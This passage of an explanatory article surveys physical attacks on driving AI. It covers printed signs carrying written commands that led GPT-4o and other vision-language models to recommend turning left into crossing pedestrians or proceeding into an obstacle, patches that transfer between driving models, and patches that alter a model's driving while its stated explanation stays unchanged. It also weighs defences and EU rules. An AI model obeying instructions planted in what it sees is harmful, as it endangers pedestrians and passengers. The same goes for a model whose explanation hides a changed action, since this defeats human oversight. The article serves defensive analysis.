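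They also tested printed signs on a small robot car in a university building. A second robot blocked the way, so the right answer was to stop, but the attacker wanted the model to output "proceed". The table shows how often each model output the attacker's command. The driving rows cover only photos that the search had not used, and the ranges for the robot car cover two placements of the sign.

| Test | Model | Without the written sign | With the written sign |
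|---|---|---|---|
| Driving photos | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Driving photos | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car's photos | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8–92.5% |
| Robot car's photos | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1–54.3% |

InternVL gave the attacker's answer on a third of the driving photos even without a sign, and adding the sign raised that share by only 18 percentage points. That increase is small relative to the reported spread of about 15 points either side of each average. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to hijack because it reads text better. If so, improving a model's reading could make it easier to hijack, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

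One driving photo showed pedestrians crossing in front of the car. Without the attacker's sign, GPT-4o answered that the car should stop to avoid hitting pedestrians or other vehicles. With the sign in view, it still identified the pedestrians but told the car to turn left, which was unsafe because they were crossing. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also produced a left turn, so a driver might not understand the command the car was following.

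In another example, the picture showed a real, unaltered stop sign. GPT-4o recommended stopping, but when the researchers added a written command elsewhere in the scene, it recommended a left turn. One example can't establish a success rate, but it shows that an attacker may not need to alter the stop sign.

GPT-4o made a similar mistake with the robot car. It described the obstacle and warned of a possible collision, then told the car to proceed because the sign suggested "it is safe to move forward".

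The robot car's percentages are shares of photos in which the model gave the wrong command, so they don't measure how often the car would have crashed. UC Santa Cruz reports that the printed signs overrode the car's navigation, but doesn't say how many drives there were. In the drone tasks, which used simulated scenes, the signs succeeded in 66% to 93% of the images used to design them.

None of these tests involved a production car, and neither model had special training for driving. CHAI also makes the attack easier by assuming that the attacker knows the prompt the system gives its model. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*. Across ten models, their printed commands succeeded 70% to 98% of the time in simulation, and more than 80% of the time on a small ground vehicle with a camera. Keeping the prompt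 secret therefore probably gives little protection, though this study didn't test a road car either.

### Does the category distinction survive?

A written command doesn't belong to any sign category. It also doesn't fit the distinction between legible alterations and adversarial patterns, because people can read it but would mostly ignore it, knowing that a stranger's placard has no legal force. GPT-4o read the words correctly but mistakenly followed them as an instruction. In the pedestrian example, its explanation even gave the traffic signal and road markings as the reasons for the left turn.

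If a real sign is in view, the written command can at least be compared with the sign's official meaning. If the command makes a car turn left at a stop sign without stopping, the car behaves much as if it had misread the sign as a mandatory left turn, which would be a cross-category error. But the sign's distinctive outline no longer makes the error harder to cause, because the car could still turn even if a lidar scan correctly found an octagon.

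The comparison fails when there is no sign to contradict, as with the robot blocking the corridor. A severity matrix fails too, because its columns are the signs the system might report, so it has no column for turning left because of the text on a poster. The columns would have to be actions, such as stopping, continuing or turning, which is closer to Liu and colleagues' scheme.

The rows would also have to change, because the harm depends on what is around the car. Turning left may be harmless at an empty junction and fatal when people are crossing.

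### Do patches transfer between driving models?

Vision-language models are also vulnerable to computed patterns that contain no readable words. In a drone task, Burbano and colleagues tested a patch that covered 5.5% of the image, and it worked only 10% of the time. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, had much more success against three models built for driving: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD.

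The patches were on bus-shelter advertisements and billboards in a driving simulator, not on road signs. One was meant to make the models recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and the other turning right into a concrete barrier. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with 4% to 6% without a patch.

The errors lasted an average of six to eight consecutive frames taken half a second apart, or three to four seconds. A car at 30 km/h needs about that long to cover the 30 metres from which the bus-shelter patch is visible, so ignoring brief errors would not have helped much.

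An attacker usually won't know which model a car uses. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the same team computed a patch for each model and tried it on the other two. The table shows the attack success rates (%) at the pedestrian crossing.

| Patch computed for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
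| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

Patches were less effective on other models but still worked 58% to 72% of the time, and 62% to 74% in the highway test. These rates are high for a targeted attack, and higher than those of Jia and colleagues' speed limit pattern on most other detectors.

In Fernandez and colleagues' results, patches transferred best between LeapVAD and OmniDrive, in both directions and in both scenarios. The paper's transfer ratios don't show this because the ratio for LeapVAD's patch on OmniDrive doesn't follow the paper's own formula. Fernandez and colleagues instead suggest that patches transfer best between Dolphins and LeapVAD because the two models use similar types of image processor. With only five simulated runs per combination and scenario, I wouldn't put much weight on any explanation of the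 differences.

Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, found that faint digital changes to driving videos also transfer between models. The attack succeeded on 71% to 97% of videos with two general-purpose models, but on only 46% to 47% with Dolphins, which was trained on driving. Such training may therefore help, which is one reason not to apply CHAI's percentages directly to cars. But the attack counted as successful if the model described the scene in sufficiently different words, and a car might drive the same way after either description.

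Nobody printed a patch in any of these three studies. Attacks on ordinary sign detectors mostly failed when the Irvine team tried them on real cars, and these patches might also fail.

### Which cars use these models?

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two components of the AI in its robotaxis. A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed into the part that plans the car's path. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the vision-language model can prompt the car to take another route even if the lane is clear.

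Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the model's contributions "hints" and describes such models as too slow for real-time control. The car also uses detailed maps, and a separate system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. A written command would therefore have to get past much more than in DriveLM. It seems more likely to cause an unnecessary detour than to send the car into a pedestrian, but Waymo has not published a test of this.

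Some cars on sale in China use XPeng's VLA 2.0, which reached three of the company's models in March 2026, according to EV Magazine's *Beijing traffic, zero takeovers*. Although "VLA" stands for "vision-language-action", CleanTechnica's *Volkswagen becomes XPENG's first customer for VLA 2.0 intelligent driving system* (2026) reports that the system goes from images to actions without a language layer in between. CHAI works by changing the written answer that such a layer would produce, so its results can't be assumed to apply to VLA 2.0.

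The public information about other companies is less clear. *DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026), a press release, reports that the Chinese supplier's driving systems are in more than 250,000 production cars but doesn't specify how many use the new model. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing systems that go directly from sensor data to steering. The companies say these systems can reason like people, but that alone doesn't show whether they would follow instructions written on a sign.

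No published study appears to have tested written commands on a production car or a robotaxi, but outsiders can study a model that carmakers may build on. NVIDIA has released Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model that explains its decisions in words, and lets companies use smaller models trained from it in commercial products. Reading those explanations may not be enough to catch an attack, since *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) describes patches computed to change an Alpamayo model's planned driving while keeping its written answer the same.

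## Which defences work against which kind of alteration?

A defence can catch an altered sign only if it uses something the attacker hasn't changed. A pattern of stickers on a stop sign leaves its octagonal shape intact, so a better classifier or a laser scan may still identify the sign. A strip of tape that turns the 3 in 35 into an 8 changes the only digit that distinguishes the two limits, so the car needs another source, such as a map, to recover the true limit.

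The table's ratings of the main defences are partly inferred, because tests rarely separate errors within a sign category from errors across categories.

| Defence | Cross-category pattern | Same-category pattern | Legible alteration (35 to 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the classifier | some protection | some, probably less | none |
| Checking the outline with lidar | strong for stop signs, weak between round signs | none for speed limits | none |
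| Checking against a map | strong if the map records the sign | strong for large changes in the limit | strong for large changes in the limit |
| Redesigning signs | promising in tests | promising in tests | possible but untested |
| Repairing signs | works once someone notices | works once someone notices | works once someone notices |
| Sending the limit digitally | strong if the message is genuine | strong if the message is genuine | strong if the message is genuine |

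### Training the classifier

Most published defences are designed to make the classifier itself harder to fool. *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (Khan, Chowdhury and Khan, 2022) combines several older ideas in a system that crops and resizes each image at random, reads any letters on the sign with text recognition, and settles disagreements by a vote. The system classified 99% of unaltered American signs correctly and averaged 88% under four digital attacks. Those attacks made faint changes across the whole image, so the 88% is a poor guide to the system's accuracy on signs with stickers.

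A newer method, LAMDA, uses written descriptions of signs to train the classifier. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* explains how it works. Before training, a vision-language model describes each kind of sign in a sentence that covers its shape, colours and symbols. A text encoder then converts the descriptions and the signs' names into lists of numbers, so that the computer can measure how similar two of them are. The classifier learns by minimising

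$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{proto}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for choosing the wrong label. The second grows when the network's internal representation of a picture is closer to another sign's description than to the correct sign's description. The third grows when the network's scores don't reflect how similar the signs' names are. Setting both weights, $\lambda$ and $\mu$, to 1 worked best. After training, the researchers discard everything to do with text, so the classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one.

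The content of the descriptions matters. Compared with ordinary training, the real descriptions raised one network's accuracy under a shadow attack by 12.5 percentage points, while irrelevant text lowered it by 6.4.

The team compared LAMDA with nine other defences on German and American signs, using four networks and three attacks: shadows, patches of light and RP2 stickers. LAMDA improved accuracy in all 24 combinations, while each of the other defences reduced it in at least one. In the table, the first two rows show LAMDA's largest gains, and the last two show its highest and lowest accuracy against stickers.

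| Attack | Signs | Network | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with LAMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | German | ResNet-18 | 61.4% | 73.9% |
| Light | American | ResNet-34 | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| Stickers | German | Swin-T | 66.9% | 69.1% |
| Stickers | American | ViT-B/16 | 43.6% | 46.5% |

Even with LAMDA, the networks misread between 31% and 54% of the images with stickers. Against stickers on German signs, simple image processing sometimes worked better than LAMDA. Reducing the number of colour levels raised ViT-B/16's accuracy by 9.0 points, while LAMDA raised it by 1.9. JPEG compression raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 8.7 points, while LAMDA raised it by 4.4. But JPEG compression lowered ResNet-18's accuracy under shadows by 11.8 points. LAMDA's main advantage is that a carmaker can use it without knowing which attack to expect.

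These results probably overstate how well LAMDA works. The team computed the attacks against two fixed models, GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, and didn't test patterns designed against the LAMDA-trained network itself. All four networks also scored 99.99% on unaltered German signs, above the best score on the GTSRB leaderboard, so the test images may have been easier than the official ones.

In the physical test with a stickered 35 mph sign, LAMDA raised the number of correct readings from 6 to 12 out of 16, but all 16 readings came from photographs of that one sign.

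The researchers don't report whether LAMDA prevents some kinds of misreading better than others. It seems likely to help more with misreadings across categories, because descriptions of a stop sign and a speed limit sign differ in shape, colour and wording, while descriptions of a 30 and an 80 limit may differ only in the number. The name-based penalty even teaches the network to treat signs with similar names as similar.

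Other measures make better use of the readings a car already has. The severity-weighted vote that Gao and colleagues tested reduces the most harmful errors. Spatial memorisation, which *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* found in most of the cars it tested, keeps a stop sign in the car's memory once it has been detected. Neither measure can recover the correct reading if the camera never made one.

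### Why better reading can't catch a legible alteration

If an altered 35 sign looks exactly like a genuine 85, a classifier has to give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them however well it is trained.

Real alterations are rarely that perfect. Tape may have a visible edge or reflect light differently from the printed digit, and a sharper camera could detect this at close range. From far away, the digit covers only a few pixels, so those clues disappear. McAfee couldn't fool a 2020 car with its altered sign, but its limited test doesn't show whether the newer camera read the digit better or the car rejected 85 for some other reason.

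A system could also check road signs for tampering and disregard any that have tape on them. This would be a separate task from reading the number, and the system would have to distinguish tampering from dirt, snow and the many harmless stickers on real signs. Even if the check worked, it would show only that the sign was unreliable, and the car would still need another way to determine the speed limit.

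Text recognition doesn't help either, since it would read "85".

### Checking the limit against the road

A car can check whether a speed limit is plausible by comparing the camera's reading with a map, the type of road and the previous limit.

How much weight the car should give the camera depends on how often limits differ from the map and how often the camera makes that particular mistake. If $r$ is a camera reading of 85 on a road that the map lists as 35, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the limit really is 85:

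$$\frac{P(85\mid r)}{P(35\mid r)}=\frac{P(85)}{P(35)}\times\frac{P(r\mid 85)}{P(r\mid 35)}$$

The first fraction on the right compares how common the two limits are on roads that the map lists as 35. The second compares how often the camera reports 85 for signs that show 85 and for signs that show 35.

In an invented example, 98% of the roads that the map lists as 35 really have that limit, almost 2% have changed to 45, and one in 100,000 has a limit of 85. The camera reads a limit correctly 99% of the time, and misreads a 35 as any particular other limit once in 1,000 times. If the camera reads 85, the odds are about 99 to 1 that the limit is still 35, so the car should ignore the reading. If it reads 45, the odds are about 20 to 1 that the limit really has changed, so the car should accept the reading.

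Checking a sign against a map protects well against a large change in the speed limit, whether the attacker used tape or a computed pattern, but poorly against a small one. The pattern that made a detector read 40 as 60 would be much harder to reject than McAfee's 85, because many roads have a limit of 60. An attacker who knows about the check can choose a plausible limit. The check would still reduce the harm, since a car doing 45 in a 35 zone is much less dangerous than one doing 85.

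Simpler rules can catch some errors without a detailed map. Thatcham's test cars displayed limits of 15 and 100 mph, which a list of the limits used in Britain would have ruled out. Comparing each new reading with the previous limit also helps, because a jump from 35 to 85 is unusual unless the car has just joined a faster road. Repeated signs help as well, because altering one doesn't stop the car from reading the next.

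Maps can also protect against cross-category changes. If a map records a stop sign at a junction, the car can prepare to stop even when its camera system misreads the sign as a speed limit sign. This works only if the map includes that sign and records which approach to the junction it controls.

All of these checks will sometimes reject a correct reading, because road authorities change limits, set temporary ones at roadworks and vary others by the hour. Combining sources can also replace a correct reading with a wrong one. This may have happened in the Belgian test, where a Tesla recognised 30 km/h signs but often gave the limit as 50.

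As a compromise, a car could accept a lower limit immediately but require a second source before accepting a much higher one. It would then respond to a real roadworks sign and ignore a false 85. But it would sometimes drive too slowly after a genuine increase, and an attacker could still slow it down by making an 80 look like a 30.

### What European speed assistance rules require

The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 made intelligent speed assistance compulsory and allows the system to take the speed limit from road signs, signals from roadside equipment, electronic maps or a combination of these.

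If the driver exceeds the speed limit the system has determined, the car has to respond with a warning or through the accelerator, for example by making the pedal push back. The driver must still be able to go faster, and can also switch the system off, although it comes back on the next time the car starts.

The override works well against an alteration that lowers the limit. A driver whose car reads an 80 sign as 30 will probably notice the warning, look at the road and carry on at 80. An alteration that raises the limit is harder to notice because its main effect is to prevent the warning. Speed assistance of this kind doesn't make the car accelerate, but a cruise control that adopts the misread limit can.

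### Redesigning the signs

Road authorities could instead make the signs themselves harder to misread. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, treat the appearance of the signs as something a computer can improve along with the classifier:

$$\min_{S,\,F}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;L\big(F(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of sign designs, $F$ is the classifier, and $x$ is a picture of a sign with the correct label $y$. The attacker picks the change $\delta$ that maximises the loss $L$, and the computer searches for the designs and classifier that keep this worst-case loss small. Ordinary adversarial training solves the same problem with the designs fixed.

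The researchers kept each sign's outline and border and changed only the symbol and its colour. For each of seven signs, they tried five alternative drawings of the symbol, trained classifiers on each and chose the drawing that was hardest to attack. They then adjusted the colours in small steps while continuing to train the classifier. Changing the colours helped more than changing the drawings.

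They tested the new designs with simulated stickers that covered about 5% of the image. The attack was white-box, and any wrong label counted as a success. A ResNet-18 classifier already adversarially trained against such stickers classified 67.5% of the attacked signs correctly with the current designs and 83.9% with the new ones. Its accuracy on unaltered signs rose slightly, from 95.8% to 97.1%. The accuracy of a smaller network, MobileNet, rose from 45.3% to 69.9% under attack.

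In an online study with 108 participants, those who saw the sticker-resistant signs identified 93% correctly, compared with 94% for those who saw the current signs. All participants saw a legend first, and the study didn't test people with colour blindness, who might struggle with a design that relies on colour.

The seven signs included prohibitions and warnings but no speed limits or stop signs. Redesign could matter most for speed limits, because those signs now differ only in their digits and it would add a second difference. If the 3 on every 30 sign were blue and the 8 on every 80 sign were red, turning a 3 into an 8 with black tape would produce a combination that exists on no real sign, and the car could reject it. Redesign might therefore make even a legible alteration detectable, although nobody has tested this.

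Colour is a limited defence. The computer tended to choose colours at the extremes of what a screen can display. Apart from white, there are only seven of these, too few to give even the eight speed limits in GTSRB a colour each. Shua and colleagues describe their method as "not yet ready for real-world deployment".

*RED* (2024), short for Robust Environmental Design, spreads the identifying pattern over the whole sign. A classifier can then recognise the sign from any small part of it, so covering one part doesn't remove the message. This would fail on current speed limit signs, because most small parts show only white background or rim, which are the same on all of them.

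With rectangular patches covering 10% of the sign, accuracy was 75% for current American signs and 99% for the new designs, in both digital and physical tests. With patches covering 30%, it fell to 63% for the current signs and about 95% for the new ones. Accuracy for current German signs was already 91% with the smaller patches, so a redesign could improve it less.

### The cost of changing millions of signs

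New signs would cause errors in cars that had learned only the old ones. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, tested this with computer-generated pictures of 24 signs. Classifiers trained on the current Austrian symbols correctly read 98.9% of the pictures showing those symbols, but only 80.2% of the pictures showing a proposed new set, which a designer had drawn to be easier for people to read. Classifiers trained on the new set read 98.7% of its pictures correctly, so the new symbols were about as easy to learn.

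Most signs were still read correctly after the change, but accuracy on the worst one fell to 12%. A country that redesigned its signs would therefore need carmakers to update the software in existing cars first, and some older cars may never get an update.

Maletzky and colleagues also found that the classifiers relied heavily on a sign's symbol and only sometimes on its border. This suggests that the outline protects less against cross-category errors than its prominence to a driver would imply.

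Neither redesign study estimates the cost of replacing signs. The Utah survey counted more than 97,000 signs on state roads and interstates. Authorities would probably replace signs as they wore out, so cars would have to recognise both designs for years. An attacker could still alter the old ones during that time.

### Repairing signs and sending limits digitally

Cleaning or replacing an altered sign removes every kind of physical mark, whether it makes machines misread the sign as one in the same category or in a different one. It also deals with ordinary wear. But the repair is delayed until somebody notices the alteration, and the marks that best fool machines may be the ones people overlook. Mounting signs higher reduces vandalism, but on many roads anyone with a ladder could still reach them.

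Cars could help find altered signs by reporting any sign that disagrees with the map. If several cars report the same sign, the road authority has a reason to inspect it, because either the sign or the map needs correcting.

A road authority can also send the speed limit directly to the car. Franze, Seydel and colleagues tested this on two Bavarian motorways in May 2017 (*Evaluation of Traffic Control Systems as ITS Infrastructure for Automated Driving*). They sent a device in a car the same changing speed limits and warnings that the electronic signs over the lanes displayed.

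On average, a message took 7.1 seconds to get from the control centre to the car, and most took between 4 and 9. The sign needed 2.7 seconds to respond, so the car typically received the message 4.4 seconds after the sign changed. At 120 km/h, a car travels almost 150 metres in that time. This could matter when a limit drops suddenly because of an accident, so the car would do better to rely on its camera until the message arrives. A delay of a few seconds wouldn't matter for a fixed sign whose limit hasn't changed in years.

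The trial didn't include fixed signs, which are the ones people can reach and alter. Extending the system to them would require an accurate digital record of every sign, which is much the same as a good map.

Altering a sign's face does not affect a digital message, so the message can correct a legible alteration as easily as an adversarial pattern. However, attackers could forge the message itself. A false message could reach a whole region rather than only the cars that pass one sign, so cars would need a reliable way to check who sent it.

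### Defences for vision-language models

A car that uses a vision-language model needs protection from both patches and written commands. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defends against patches. It rebuilds each image block by block and compares the result with the original. If the differences are concentrated in one area, it treats that area as a patch and covers it with grey. If they are spread over the whole image, it treats them as faint, deliberately added noise and inserts words into the model's instructions to steer the model's attention back to the scene.

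The researchers tested it on Dolphins and three general-purpose models, using seven attacks. In the most relevant test, they added digital patches to mandatory, prohibition and warning signs and asked Dolphins questions about the signs. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers.

Without an attack, the Dolphins model scored 55.6%. The strongest patches reduced this to 50.9%, and the NutVLM defence raised it to 53.6%. The patches did fairly little damage, so the defence had little to repair. Averaged over all levels of attack, including none, the defence raised the score from 52.5% to 56.3%. These scores measure the quality of the model's answers, not how many signs it read correctly or whether its mistakes crossed categories.

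Detection was also unreliable. The system correctly classified 71.9% of driving images as clean, patched or covered in noise. In a car, a false alarm could lead it to grey out a genuine sign. Greying out a real patch may also hide the digit that distinguishes one speed limit from another. Peng and colleagues found that the defence helped less as patches grew and hid more of the scene.

None of the seven attacks used readable words, so the tests don't cover commands like CHAI's. The system might rebuild a printed placard as easily as any other ordinary object, and so not flag it. Covering all text would stop the command but also hide stop signs and legitimate roadworks notices. A separate check on the planned path, like Waymo's, looks more promising because it can block a turn towards pedestrians whatever led the model to plan it.

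### What European authorities ask of carmakers

European authorities have begun to treat altered signs as a security problem. On 30 January 2026, the NIS Cooperation Group, a group of EU governments, published a risk assessment with the European Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The assessment, *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), identifies 107 risks. One of the 14 it ranks highest is that an attacker uses adversarial techniques to change how an automated driving system behaves, and its first example is the 2018 version of the sticker research by Eykholt and colleagues.

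According to the assessment, there is no recorded attack aimed directly at the AI inside a car, but such an attack would be hard to prove. The experts consulted thought one was plausible and could kill people, especially on a large scale.

The NIS Cooperation Group doesn't propose a specific defence for road signs, but points to existing protection under UN Regulation 155, which requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. The group says the regulation covers manipulated sensor inputs, and that a carmaker has to show before approval that it can detect, prevent and monitor such attacks. The group also expects sensors that support automated driving to have a safe fallback, such as handing control to the driver or shutting the system down.

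A fallback of this kind starts only when the car detects a problem. If the camera reads an altered sign as 85 with high confidence, the car detects no problem, so the carmaker would need a map or another independent source to trigger the fallback. Regulation 155 has no standard set of altered signs that a car must read correctly.

The assessment is not legally binding. Its main recommendations concern suppliers that a foreign government could pressure into tampering with vehicles. Such tampering could affect far more cars than stickers on a sign.
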